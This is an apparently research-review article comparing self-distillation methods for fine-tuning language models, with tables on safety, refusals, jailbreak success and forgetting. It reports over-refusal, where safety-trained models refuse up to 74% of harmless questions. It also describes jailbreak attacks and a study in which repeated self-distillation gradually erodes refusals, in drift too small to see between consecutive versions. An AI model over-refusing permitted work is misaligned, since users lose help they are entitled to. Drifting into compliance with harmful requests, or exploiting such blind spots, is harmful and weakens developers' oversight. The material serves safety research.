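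$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\sum_n \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot\mid c,x,y_{<n})\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<n})\big)\right]$$

Here $c$ is the instruction that only the teacher receives. It requires a refusal if the request is harmful and a direct, complete answer if it is harmless, so the developer has to label every request in advance. The formula shows forward KL, but the main experiments used an equal mix of forward and reverse KL. On Qwen3-0.6B, forward KL alone produced fewer harmful answers than the mix (11.8% against 15.4%) but more wrong refusals (10.3% against 6.4%).

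#### Choosing the teacher's instruction

A demonstration of the right tool call contains the answer, whereas an instruction to refuse may simply fail. Fu and colleagues therefore measure how well each instruction works before any training. The teacher flip rate is the share of harmful requests that get an unsafe answer without the instruction and a safe answer with it:

$$\mathrm{TFR}(c)=\frac{\#\{\text{requests answered unsafely without } c \text{ and safely with } c\}}{\#\{\text{harmful requests}\}}$$

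The researchers had GPT-5.5 write 30 candidate instructions of varying strength, length and style, and chose the one with the highest flip rate. The chosen instruction forbids even partial or educational answers. On Qwen3-0.6B, it flipped 77.5% of the requests, compared with 11% for a milder instruction.

To check that the flip rate predicts the outcome of training, they trained each of three models with each of three instructions. In every model, a higher flip rate went with fewer harmful answers after training. Three instructions per model is a small test, but the differences were large. Qwen3-0.6B gave harmful answers on 73% of HarmBench after training with the mildest instruction and 5% with the strictest.

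The flip rate does not cover harmless requests. Fu and colleagues report that over-refusal did not rise with the flip rate, but their detailed results show a clear rise on WildBenign, a set of harmless requests. Qwen3-0.6B refused 0.3% of these requests after training with the mildest instruction and about 24% after training with either of the other two. These runs used only 96 harmful requests, and the full-scale runs did better.

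#### Correcting the first few tokens

Fu and colleagues argue that safety training should concentrate on the start of the answer, where the model begins to comply or refuse. They measured how far Qwen3-0.6B's predictions were from the instructed teacher's at each token of 500 answers that Qwen3-0.6B had written to harmful requests. The gap was largest in the first ten tokens and shrank after about thirty. It was also large at particular words, such as "Sure" and "Here".

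OPSA's loss follows this pattern automatically because it is zero wherever the teacher and student agree. If both assign probability 0.6 to "cannot" and 0.4 to "won't" as the next word of a refusal, OPSA does not change the student. SFT still raises the probability of whichever word the training text contains, and these changes cancel only on average over many examples.

Fu and colleagues overstate a real contrast when they describe SFT as treating all tokens alike. SFT also makes its strongest updates on improbable tokens, and most tokens in a familiar text are already probable. After training, OPSA's student was closer to the teacher than ThinkSafe's was. However, this comparison favours OPSA because the teacher was given the instruction used in OPSA's training, while ThinkSafe had used a different one.

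#### Five models with matched requests

In the main comparison, every method used the 40,000 requests in SafeChain and trained all the model's weights. The safety score is 100 minus the average of five error rates, three for harmful answers and two for wrong refusals. The reasoning score is the average score on five tests of mathematics, science and coding. Each table cell gives the safety score, then the reasoning score.

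| Model | Base model | SafeChain | ThinkSafe | OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 59.8 / 51.7 | 71.0 / 39.1 | 82.7 / 44.3 | 88.2 / 48.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 70.4 / 71.4 | 75.2 / 66.3 | 89.9 / 67.8 | 92.9 / 72.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.3 / 84.0 | 79.3 / 84.3 | 96.1 / 83.3 | 96.4 / 86.6 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 55.8 / 61.2 | 68.3 / 59.8 | 69.2 / 57.6 | 78.1 / 60.9 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 67.0 / 73.0 | 78.9 / 69.5 | 90.8 / 71.1 | 93.1 / 71.8 |

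OPSA beat ThinkSafe on both safety and reasoning in all five models, by an average of 4.00 points and 3.04 points respectively. ThinkSafe beat SafeChain by an average of 11 points on safety and 1 point on reasoning, although SafeChain preserved reasoning better in two models. The average safety tax, meaning the reasoning points lost through safety training, was 4.5 for SafeChain, 3.5 for ThinkSafe and about 1 for OPSA, if gains in reasoning count as zero tax. ThinkSafe's tax is higher here than in Lee and colleagues' experiments, probably in part because Lee and colleagues trained adapters.

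More than half of OPSA's average lead in reasoning comes from HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, where it led by 8.7 points. It led by 0.9 and 1.5 points on the two mathematics tests. Each result comes from a single training run.

Fu and colleagues credit the fresh answers for OPSA's safety gain, but OPSA also differed from ThinkSafe in three other ways. It used a stricter instruction, selected from 30 candidates. Its teacher also had an instruction for harmless requests, and its loss compared full probabilities instead of single tokens. When Lee and colleagues kept ThinkSafe's instruction and switched to on-policy training, safety barely changed. This suggests that much of OPSA's gain may come from its teacher. Running ThinkSafe with OPSA's instructions would test this.

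The gains were also uneven. On Qwen3-1.7B, OPSA cut harmful answers from 13.8% to 3.9% but raised wrong refusals from 4.6% to 11.9%. On WildBenign alone, the model refused 21% of harmless requests with OPSA, compared with 8% with ThinkSafe.

Results against attacks were also mixed. OPSA did best against attacks that start the model's reply with compliant text, as expected of a method that corrects the first tokens. The success rate of these attacks fell to zero on two of the Qwen models and from 14.3% to 3.6% on R1-Distill-1.5B. But OPSA did worse than ThinkSafe on three of the five models against PAIR, an automated attack that adapts to the model's replies.

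| Model | PAIR success: base model | ThinkSafe | OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 49.5 | 25.8 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 41.3 | 22.0 | 17.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.8 | 8.6 | 12.8 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 48.8 | 34.8 | 25.8 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 44.4 | 18.0 | 20.5 |

A model with a high average safety score can also be vulnerable to repeated attacks. Fu and colleagues tested models with a large set of human-written jailbreak prompts. Only 0.7% of the attempts on the OPSA version of Qwen3-8B succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded for 62% of the harmful behaviours. That is better than ThinkSafe's 91%, but an attacker who tried enough prompts could still elicit most of the behaviours.

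*Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) is a related method that trains on the attacks directly. The teacher receives the plain harmful request, which it usually refuses, and the student receives a disguised version. Training otherwise uses on-policy self-distillation, as in OPSA. The researchers report fewer successful attacks than with earlier defences and little loss on multiple-choice tests. The trained model could also return to refusing after a compliant opening.

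### Refusing only part of a topic

ThinkSafe and OPSA rely on broad categories of harm, but a particular product may need a finer rule. For instance, an assistant for civics lessons might have to decline to write a leaflet that plays on pensioners' fears, but still summarise each party's pension policy. In *Safety for Whom?* (September 2026), López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues adapted ThinkSafe's method to this problem and taught Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation.

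Their first difficulty was that one attempt per request left 19.9% of the requests without an accepted refusal. ThinkSafe's recipe would drop these requests, although they are probably the ones the model most needs to train on. Retrying with progressively firmer instructions cut that share to 0.2%.

Training on the completed set of refusals raised the refusal rate on manipulative requests from 9.5% to 84.8%. The rate of unsafe answers on three general sets of harmful requests also fell, from 26.3% to 0.1%, even though the training data covered only politics. However, the model had learned to refuse in general, and it now refused 74% of the harmless questions in XSTest, up from 2%.

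Adding harmless examples fixed most of this, and the source of the answers again made a difference. In a comparable run, XSTest refusals were 15.2% after adding harmless requests answered by an outside model, versus 5.2% when Qwen3-8B had written the answers itself. Qwen3-8B's answers had also passed a check that the outside model's had not, so authorship may not explain the whole difference.

The most targeted fix used pairs of requests on the same subject, one manipulative and one legitimate. López-Ávila and colleagues added about 5,000 of the legitimate requests to the training data, with a KL loss that kept the model's behaviour on them close to the base model's. On 1,539 new pairs, refusals of legitimate requests fell from 32.9% to 4.2%, but refusals of manipulative ones also fell, from 91.9% to 87.7%. These results cover one topic and come mostly from one model.

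### When repeated self-distillation weakens refusals

ThinkSafe and OPSA both keep the teacher frozen. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (October 2026), Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang studied what happens when the teacher is always the latest version of the student, and their results are the most worrying in this area.

The researchers trained two open models, Qwen3 14B and Phi-4 14B, on 20 harmful requests. At the start, both models refused every request or gave a safe reply. The only addition to the teacher's prompt was a short, harmless phrase that did not ask for compliance. Before this training, adding such a phrase to a model's prompt kept its rate of compliance with harmful requests about the same or lowered it. After each update, the new model served as both teacher and student for the next update.

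In the off-policy version, the teacher writes an answer with the phrase in its prompt, and the student learns to produce that answer without the phrase. In the on-policy version, the student writes the answer and the teacher corrects it. The researchers tested the models on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests, none of which were used in training. With off-policy training, compliance rose from 31% to 97% for Qwen3 14B and from 26% to 94% for Phi-4 14B. With on-policy training on the same phrase, compliance rose to between 47% and 57% for both models, and with another harmless phrase it rose to 73% for Qwen3 14B.

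The effect did not depend on a fixed phrase. In another experiment, a second model played a friendly user who accepted refusals. In on-policy training, this user praised each answer, and compliance rose from 31% to as much as 55%. In off-policy training, the user only said beforehand how explanations should be presented, and compliance reached as much as 64%.

Training on particular harmless requests that the researchers found had the same effect, but training on randomly chosen harmless requests did not. They also mixed harmful and random harmless requests. The table gives compliance on SORRY-Bench in per cent.

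| Training requests | Qwen3 off-policy | Qwen3 on-policy | Phi-4 off-policy | Phi-4 on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 31 | 31 | 26 | 26 |
| 15 harmful, 5 harmless | 88 | 49 | 99 | 79 |
| 10 harmful, 10 harmless | 84 | 48 | 94 | 98 |
| 5 harmful, 15 harmless | 72 | 14 | 90 | 75 |
| Only selected harmless ones | 83 | 53 | 70 | 70 |

On-policy training was usually the safer of the two, but Phi-4 reached 98% with it when the requests were evenly mixed. The comparison is rough because the two versions used different learning rates and numbers of passes over the data.

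In off-policy training across six sizes of Qwen3, the rise in compliance grew steadily with model size. The 0.6B model became slightly safer, while compliance in the 32B model rose by 64 points. Small models complied more often to begin with, which left them less room to get worse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also point out that larger models respond more strongly to their prompts, so the phrase gives the student more to learn from.

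The results may look worse than those of an ordinary run for two reasons. First, for each setting, the researchers report the checkpoint with the highest compliance on a validation set, after excluding models that had begun to write nonsense. Second, compliance on SORRY-Bench does not always mean useful help. The Qwen model trained off-policy on selected harmless requests scored 83% on SORRY-Bench but 24% on StrongREJECT, which rates how harmful a reply is. Even so, some of the models gave long, organised answers to dangerous requests.

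Ordinary capability tests would not have detected this loss of safety, because the models trained on harmful requests scored about as well as before on GSM8K and IFEval. This is the reverse of the safety tax, in which models become safer but reason less well.

#### Why small steps add up

Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that the phrase slightly changes the teacher's predictions for the first few tokens of an answer. The student learns this change and becomes the next teacher, and the phrase then changes its predictions again. This fits their measurements, which show the models moving steadily further from the starting model during training, mostly in the first few tokens.

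Two control experiments suggest that the moving teacher caused the rise in compliance. Compliance did not rise when the researchers froze the teacher or when they ran SFT on the starting model's 20 safe answers. It also stayed flat or fell, as expected, when they used a phrase that discouraged the model from helping.

A simple calculation shows how much a moving reference point can matter. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of opening with compliance, and the phrase always raises the log-odds of such an opening by $\delta=0.3$. With a frozen teacher, the student can only move from its starting log-odds $s_0$ to $s_0+\delta$, which is a 1.3% chance. With a teacher that moves, the log-odds after $k$ rounds are

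$$s_k=s_0+k\,\delta$$

The chance of a compliant opening is 17% after 10 rounds and 80% after 20.

After 20 rounds, the KL divergence of the final model from the original is 3.2 nats, although the divergence between consecutive versions never exceeds about 0.011 nats and adds up to less than 0.23. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the step size, so the divergences of many short steps can add up to much less than that of one long step. A developer who compares each version only with the one before would see almost no change, and would have to compare it with the original model to detect the drift.

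The real process must be more complicated than the calculation, in which the phrase favours compliance from the first round. In the experiments, the phrases did not raise the starting models' compliance. Perhaps the phrases only made the usual refusal openings a little less likely, and the move towards compliance came later. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call their account a hypothesis and can't yet say which phrases are dangerous.

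#### Which methods are exposed

A frozen teacher limits how far ThinkSafe and OPSA can drift, but both teams suggest repeated rounds or updating the teacher as a next step. With an instruction to refuse, the drift would more likely be towards refusing too much.

Shenfeld and colleagues' SDFT already has a moving teacher, which moves about 1% of the way towards the student at each update. In the calculation above, if the student kept up with its teacher, this would slow the drift to about one step of $\delta$ per hundred updates, but not stop it. However, each SDFT prompt comes with its own demonstration, which may keep pulling the teacher back towards the task, and different demonstrations don't necessarily all push refusals in the same direction. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan's proof that SDFT preserves old behaviour assumes such a pull towards the task, which a fixed phrase with no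 information about the task doesn't provide.

The experiments use models from two families, with up to 32B parameters, and most of the experiments train on requests that no developer would choose for this purpose. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave open whether refusals also weaken when the repeated rounds of training teach something useful, such as coding.

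## Comparisons with well-tuned fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Self-distillation looks better when the ordinary SFT it is compared with forgets more, and how much SFT forgets depends heavily on its settings. When Shenfeld and colleagues compared SFT with their on-policy method, SDFT, they chose SFT's settings by the new skill alone. In November 2026, Joshi and colleagues repeated the comparison and also took into account what each model retained. Below, "SDFT" always means Shenfeld and colleagues' method.

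### Gentler settings for SFT

Joshi and colleagues started with Shenfeld and colleagues' tool-calling task, using the same model (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct), data and six general benchmarks. They ran SFT with two groups of settings. The gentler group used a fifth of the other's learning rate and a quarter of its batch size. All figures are percentages, averaged over three runs.

| Training | Tool calling | IFEval | HumanEval | TruthfulQA | Average of six benchmarks |
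|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 41.2 | 73.3 | 64.0 | 47.9 | 65.0 |
| SFT, rate 0.00005, batch 64 | 67.4 | 40.1 | 47.4 | 36.1 | 54.3 |
| SFT, rate 0.00001, batch 16 | 66.3 | 69.9 | 61.2 | 45.7 | 63.5 |
| SDFT | 67.4 | 69.1 | 65.4 | 46.9 | 64.4 |

The gentler run scored 1.03 points lower than the harsher run on tool calling, which is one question out of 97, and 9.27 points higher on the general benchmarks. A developer who looked only at tool calling would have picked the harsher run and concluded that SFT causes severe forgetting. SDFT still scored higher than the gentler run, by about a point on each measure.

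Both runs passed over the data twice, but the gentler run used smaller batches, so it made about 500 updates instead of about 126. With an optimiser like Adam, the size of an update is roughly proportional to the learning rate, so the gentler run's updates could have added up to about 80% of the harsher run's total. Taking many small steps therefore seems to have mattered more than the smaller total.

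Joshi and colleagues credit the earlier paper *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which showed that lower learning rates can reduce the loss of general ability while keeping similar performance on the new task. Wu and colleagues had seen the same effect on short Python exercises in 2025. The learning rate is therefore a serious alternative explanation for results that researchers have credited to familiar text or on-policy training.

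Learning rate and batch size also matter when a model learns skills in sequence. Joshi and colleagues trained a model on science questions and then on tool calling. With SFT at the higher learning rate and batch size in both stages, the model scored 64.3% on tool calling but forgot most of the science. When they lowered both settings in the second stage only, the SFT model learned both skills and kept its science and general abilities about as well as the SDFT model did. They also had trouble reproducing the amount of forgetting that Shenfeld and colleagues had reported for SFT, and they don't know why.

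Chen and colleagues found that their SFT models forgot far more than models trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. When Joshi and colleagues reran four of those settings, the result changed in a similar way. Each cell below gives the gain on the new task, then the average loss on the five other tasks, in percentage points.

| Model and new task | SFT, original settings | SFT, gentler settings | GRPO |
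|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 9.3 / 33.0 | 12.1 / −0.6 | 12.0 / 1.2 |
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 22.6 / 25.9 | 18.2 / 1.6 | 21.4 / 2.0 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 4.3 / 24.0 | 6.2 / 2.7 | 8.7 / 0.1 |
| Llama 1B, IFEval | 26.3 / 20.8 | 24.6 / 3.9 | 21.6 / 0.3 |

The gentler settings removed between four fifths and all of the forgetting. The models also learned more on MMLU with these settings, which suggests that the original runs were close to breaking down. GRPO kept an advantage with the 1B model, which forgot almost nothing under it. Since Joshi and colleagues ran GRPO with only one group of settings per task, it might improve with tuning too. They left out Countdown, the arithmetic puzzle on which Chen and colleagues measured some of the largest shifts, because the released demonstrations contain no reasoning.

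### Scoring gain and retention together

A fair comparison needs a rule for choosing settings that gives both methods credit for what they keep. Joshi and colleagues define the gain $\Delta_L$ as the change in accuracy on the new task and $\Delta_R$ as the change in average accuracy on old tasks, which is negative when the model forgets. Their main rule picks the settings with the highest sum:

$$U=\Delta_L+\Delta_R$$

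Their second rule sets a forgetting budget $\epsilon$ and picks the settings that learn the most without exceeding it:

$$\max\;\Delta_L\quad\text{subject to}\quad -\Delta_R\le\epsilon$$

They measured retention in nine areas: coding, instruction following (IFEval), truthfulness, general knowledge (MMLU), commonsense, working out what a pronoun refers to, mathematics, resistance to jailbreaks, and refusal of harmful requests. For each new task, they tried seven learning rates and three batch sizes. They also tried two speeds for SDFT's moving teacher, which gave SDFT twice as many chances to find good settings. They trained every version three times.

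The new tasks were science, tool calling and questions from the American bar exam. For science and the bar exam, the researchers chose settings on one set of questions and reported scores on another. The tool-calling test was too small to split, so they used the same questions for both, which inflates both methods' scores. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in percentage points. The last two columns show the gain under budgets of two and three points.

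| New task | Method | Gain | Loss | Gain minus loss | Gain, budget 2 | Gain, budget 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | SFT | 34.6 | 1.4 | 33.2 | 34.6 | 35.6 |
| | SDFT | 37.0 | 3.2 | 33.8 | 31.2 | 36.0 |
| Tool calling | SFT | 28.5 | 2.8 | 25.8 | 25.1 | 28.5 |
| | SDFT | 28.5 | 2.1 | 26.4 | 27.1 | 28.5 |
| Bar exam | SFT | 23.3 | 9.9 | 13.4 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| | SDFT | 26.7 | 5.4 | 21.3 | 8.6 | 18.5 |

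SDFT and SFT nearly tie on science and tool calling. On science, SDFT learned 2.4 points more and forgot 1.8 points more, so SFT is the better choice of the two models if the developer values a point of retention at more than 1.33 points of new skill.

On the bar exam, SDFT learned more than SFT and forgot about half as much. The gap in forgetting was largest in mathematics, where SFT's score fell by 19 points and SDFT's by 2. Both methods lost 23 points on IFEval. Many of the bar exam test questions are rewordings of training questions, so remembering legal rules helps a model do well, as does reasoning with them. SFT needed a higher learning rate to learn this material than it did for the other two tasks, which may be why self-distillation helped more here.

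The bar exam results also show a weakness of the budget rule. SDFT's gain more than doubled when the budget rose from two points to three, while SFT's didn't change. A developer who picked two points would have seen almost no difference between the methods.

#### Losses inside the average

The main rule gives the new task as much weight as nine old ones together, so a nine-point fall on one old task counts only as much as a one-point fall on the new task. After science training, the SFT model lost 1.4 points on average, with a fall of 9 points on IFEval and a rise of nearly 6 in coding.

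SDFT, which is designed to limit forgetting, lost more safety behaviour than well-tuned SFT after science training, although it also learned a little more. The base model scored 21.5% on the jailbreak test, compared with 18.0% after SFT and 13.4% after SDFT. SDFT was also slightly worse at refusing plainly harmful requests (73.0% against 75.1%). A 14B model trained on science also scored lower with SDFT than with SFT on both tests. On the bar exam task, however, SDFT kept more of both kinds of safety behaviour than SFT.

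Four of the nine areas use multiple-choice tests, whose scores barely change with fine-tuning. At the highest learning rate, scores fell by 3 to 8 points on these tests and by 20 to 49 points on tests with written answers. A retention suite of mostly multiple-choice questions would miss much of the damage.

#### How much room for error each method leaves

SDFT's clearest advantage over SFT is that it tolerates a wider range of learning rates. On all three tasks, Joshi and colleagues could raise the learning rate further with SDFT than with SFT before the model's loss of old ability grew from 2 points to 12. At learning rates too high to keep the loss within 12 points, SDFT also caused less forgetting than SFT, especially on tool calling and the bar exam.

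SDFT's settings still need to be chosen with retention in mind. On the bar exam, choosing them by new-task performance alone improved the new task by only 0.1 points and lowered performance on old tasks by 3.1 points. On science, choosing settings this way lowered old-task performance by 7.1 points for SFT and 3.2 points for SDFT.

This tuning would take much less compute if there were a warning sign during training. Joshi and colleagues looked for one in the loss on the new task and in several measures of how far the weights had moved, but neither distinguished the runs that forgot badly from those that didn't. This fits the earlier finding by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal that total weight change predicts forgetting poorly. They found that KL divergence from the base model predicts it much better, but Joshi and colleagues do not list it among their signals.

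A developer therefore has to test old abilities directly, but not in all nine areas. MMLU, a mathematics test and the test of harmful requests led to the same choice of settings as the full suite, for both methods and all three tasks. A simple search also reduced the number of SFT settings to try from 21 to 4. It starts with the smallest batch, lowers the learning rate whenever the loss exceeds two points and raises it otherwise. The search found the best settings for science and tool calling and came within 2.7 points of the best result on the bar exam.

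Training for a third pass at a low learning rate helped only slightly and did not match the gains from a higher rate. On some tasks, then, SFT involves a trade-off between learning the new task and keeping old abilities.

SDFT's creators told Joshi and colleagues that the original experiments used forward KL, computed on the student's own text, which had previously been unclear. In these reruns, SDFT training used about 1.9 times as much compute as SFT, less than the 2.5 times that Shenfeld and colleagues reported.

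### SDPO: learning from feedback

The comparison with reinforcement learning is more contentious, and most of the argument concerns a method related to SDFT. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* introduced this method, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), in January 2026. SDPO needs no expert demonstrations because the informed teacher takes feedback on the student's attempt as input instead.

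During training, the model writes eight answers to each programming problem, and a computer runs them against a set of tests. For each answer, the informed teacher's prompt can contain one of the model's correct answers to the same problem, the error message from the failed attempt, or both. The teacher then corrects the attempt token by token, as in SDFT.

The correction can be very specific. In one example, the model was asked for a function that returns all the numbers from 1 to $n$, and it wrote `range(1, n + 1)`. The feedback was "Don't include n." With that sentence in its prompt, the teacher predicted nearly all of the same answer but differed at the end of the range.

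GRPO would have treated the whole answer as equally bad. Both methods give each token an advantage, a number that says how strongly to encourage or discourage it. If $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, $\bar r$ the average reward for the group and $f$ the feedback, the advantages are

$$A^{\text{GRPO}}=r_i-\bar r,\qquad A^{\text{SDPO}}_n=\log\frac{p_\phi(y_n\mid x,f,y_{<n})}{p_\theta(y_n\mid x,y_{<n})}$$

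GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token in an answer. This advantage is zero if all eight answers fail, so the model learns nothing from the hardest problems. SDPO can still learn from the error messages.

Models learned faster with SDPO than with GRPO in most of the original tests. On 131 recent programming problems, Qwen3-8B improved from 27.9% to 48.8% with SDPO and to 41.2% with GRPO, and SDPO reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many generated answers. The same problems seem to have been used for both training and validation, with half of the validation tests also providing feedback during training, so the gain is weak evidence of improvement on new problems. SDPO's advantage grew with model size, and it did worse than GRPO with the 1.5B version of Qwen2.5.

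To measure forgetting, the researchers tested the final coding models on four other tasks. Two are sets of open-ended requests scored by a judge model, and another, MMLU-Pro, is a harder version of MMLU.

| Training | Coding | IFEval | Hard requests | Creative writing | MMLU-Pro | Average of the last four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 27.9 | 83.9 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 62.5 | 43.5 |
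| SFT on the teacher's answers | 42.7 | 83.7 | 11.2 | 8.9 | 61.9 | 41.4 |
| GRPO | 41.2 | 82.2 | 12.0 | 10.8 | 62.3 | 41.8 |
| SDPO | 48.8 | 83.2 | 12.3 | 11.1 | 62.9 | 42.4 |

SDPO learned the most and lost the least on average. However, it retained only 0.6 points more than GRPO, and all three methods lost only one or two points. The result supports the claim that SDPO can learn more than GRPO without forgetting more, but it is weak evidence that SDPO forgets less.

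### The dispute over SDPO and forgetting

In July 2026, *Denser ≠ Better* came to the opposite conclusion, based mainly on the sequence of four subjects described earlier. In that sequence, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a model that reasons at length before answering, lost most of its tool-calling ability when trained using SDPO with a frozen teacher. The average over ten tests after each stage shows when this loss happened.

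| After training on | GRPO | SDPO, frozen teacher | SDPO, teacher moving 5% per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 61.6 | 61.6 | 61.6 |
| Mathematics | 64.5 | 64.3 | 60.6 |
| Science | 66.9 | 67.0 | 55.3 |
| Tool calling | 69.1 | 59.0 | 0.1 |
| Coding | 69.9 | 52.6 | 0.0 |

Over the first two subjects, SDPO with a frozen teacher and GRPO had almost identical average scores, though SDPO's gains were more concentrated in the subject being trained, and it lost about a point on the tests outside mathematics after the first stage. Their results diverged at the third stage, when SDPO's tool-calling score fell from 48.5% to 37.4% even though the model was training on tool calls. When the researchers trained the original model on tool calls alone, SDPO raised the score from 48.9% to 55.5%, so the earlier stages must have impaired the model's ability to learn tool calling.

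Output format probably explains part of this. The mathematics and science prompts asked for the final answer in a box, while tool calls have their own strict layout. With the faster-moving teacher, the model eventually repeated the command for drawing a box. The student overused the command, and because the teacher was an average of recent versions of the student, it also gave the command a high probability. Each update then made the student more likely to use it.

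The SDPO runs in the two papers differ in almost every respect.

| | *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* | *Denser ≠ Better* |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3-8B, long reasoning switched off | Qwen3-4B-Thinking |
| New tasks | Coding | Mathematics, science, tool calling, coding |
| SDPO learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.00001 |
| Questions per SDPO update | 1 | 32 |
| Teacher | Moves 1% per update | Frozen, or moves up to 5% |
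| What the teacher sees | Correct attempts and error messages | Correct attempts |
| Loss | Reverse KL | Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric mix of the two directions |

The number of tasks is the simplest explanation for much of the conflict. The favourable result comes from a single task, and in the unfavourable study the two methods were also nearly level after one task. Nobody has shown that SDPO would keep its advantage in the favourable study's setting if the model were then trained on three more subjects.

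The learning rate is just as plausible an explanation. *Denser ≠ Better* gave SDPO ten times the learning rate of GRPO. Both rates came from the science and tool-calling experiments in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, which chose them for the best accuracy on the new tasks. This kind of selection also made SFT look worse than it needed to. In its own forgetting test, *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* used the lower of the two rates and much smaller batches for SDPO, the combination that Joshi and colleagues found safest for SFT. GRPO's learning rate in that test is unclear because the paper lists GRPO's settings only for other experiments.

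An experiment in *Denser ≠ Better* supports the same conclusion. After the mathematics stage, the researchers took an equal average of the trained and original weights. The averaged model kept 80% of the gain on competition mathematics, while its drop on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, shrank from 4.2 points to 0.7. The SDPO run had apparently changed the weights more than it needed to, and a lower learning rate might have limited the change.

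Some of its other runs look badly configured. SDPO training on mathematics lowered Qwen3-4B-Instruct's score on competition mathematics from 50.0% to 35.8%. SFT on all three subjects in sequence reduced the model's score to zero on every test. GRPO did well in the same experiment, but the other two methods had failed, so the experiment can't show how the three compare when they all work.

The study also links SDPO's forgetting to larger weight changes. A method with ten times the learning rate should change the weights more. Weight changes also did not separate good runs from bad ones in Joshi and colleagues' experiments, so they can't establish what caused the forgetting here.

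#### A reason that does not depend on settings

*Denser ≠ Better* also gives a theoretical argument that SDPO should drift more. Let $P_0$ be the base model's distribution over answers to a prompt and $P_T$ the distribution that the informed teacher trains the student towards. Among all distributions that succeed as often as $P_T$, let $Q^{*}$ be the closest to $P_0$. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_T\,\|\,P_0)-\mathrm{KL}(Q^{*}\,\|\,P_0)=\mathrm{KL}(P_T\,\|\,Q^{*})\ge 0$$

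The teacher's target can never be closer to the base model than $Q^{*}$, the closest distribution with the same success rate. Suppose the base model solves a problem by algebra 20% of the time and with a graph 10% of the time, and fails otherwise. For 90% success, $Q^{*}$ keeps the two methods in proportion, at 60% and 30%. If the teacher has a solution that uses a graph in its context, it might put 80% on the graph and 10% on algebra. That target is equally accurate but 0.61 nats further from the base model, because it also teaches the student to prefer graphs.

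This is a good reason to worry about what else a teacher passes on. But the theorem compares ideal targets, and GRPO only tends towards the closest target. The researchers also have to assume that more divergence on new prompts means more forgetting, which is often but not always true. The theorem therefore makes extra forgetting plausible but doesn't show how large it would be in a well-tuned run.

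### Varying the source of text, the teacher and the loss

Methods such as SDFT and SDPO combine several choices, so comparing complete methods can't show which choice matters. In *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (September 2026), Zuin, Huet and colleagues varied three of them separately. The student trained either on its own text or on text written by the informed teacher. The teacher was either frozen or followed the student at one of four speeds. The loss was forward or reverse KL.

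They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Ministral 3 3B with all 20 combinations on five tasks, at three learning rates and with two random seeds, for a total of 1,200 runs. They also ran SFT on the same demonstrations at seven learning rates.

Two tasks contradicted what the models already knew. One rotated the compass, so "one cell down" from $(-2,3)$ meant $(-3,3)$ instead of $(-2,2)$. The other used base nine for all numbers. The remaining tasks were tool calling, chemistry and the compass task with ordinary directions. The study measured retention as the average change on five benchmarks. Four of these are multiple-choice, so the study may understate forgetting.

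Retention was nearly the same whether the student trained on its own text or the teacher's, with a median difference of less than one point. This weighs against the view that training on the student's own text prevents forgetting. On the contradictory tasks, the models learned more from the teacher's text, by a median of 8 points. A student that defaults to base ten rarely starts a base-nine solution on its own, so a teacher correcting the student's text has few chances to show how such a solution continues.

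How fast the teacher moved affected learning the most. A slowly moving teacher usually beat a frozen one, but learning declined beyond a certain speed, and at the fastest setting Qwen did not improve on any task. The best speed varied with the task, and for tool calling and chemistry a frozen teacher was close to the best. This could explain why some researchers recommend a moving teacher and others a frozen one.

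Compared with a frozen teacher and reverse KL, tuning the teacher's speed raised Qwen's base-nine score by 42.0 points and lowered retention by 0.6 points. Keeping the teacher frozen and switching to forward KL raised the score by 5.8 points and lowered retention by 1.9. For Ministral, forward KL did not lower retention on either of the tasks that the researchers examined closely.

Zuin and colleagues compared self-distillation with SFT at the same level of new skill, so that a method would not look better at retention just because it had learned little. For Qwen, 17 of 20 families of self-distillation settings retained more than SFT did at the same gain. For Ministral, 14 of 20 did, or 11 when the researchers also chose the learning rate for each family. SFT reached the highest gain in every case except tool calling and chemistry with Qwen, but lost 3 to 21 points of retention in doing so.

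These results are more favorable to self-distillation than those of Joshi and colleagues, who found a clear advantage for SDFT on only one of three tasks. Batch size may partly explain the difference. Zuin and colleagues varied SFT's learning rate but do not report trying smaller batches, the other half of Joshi and colleagues' gentler recipe.

### The teacher's influence on retention

In *OPDArena*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) compared SFT, reinforcement learning with GRPO, and on-policy distillation from several kinds of teacher, keeping the distillation method fixed. They used about 50,000 mathematics problems to train five Qwen models that had previously only been pretrained.

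Three of the teachers were copies of the student's starting model. One had been trained with SFT on the problems, another had been trained with reinforcement learning, and the third, an informed teacher, had no further training but saw the reference solution. Each cell gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests, then on seven tests of other abilities.

| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
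|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9 / 35.2 | 26.1 / 49.8 | 26.9 / 45.5 | 31.3 / 51.4 |
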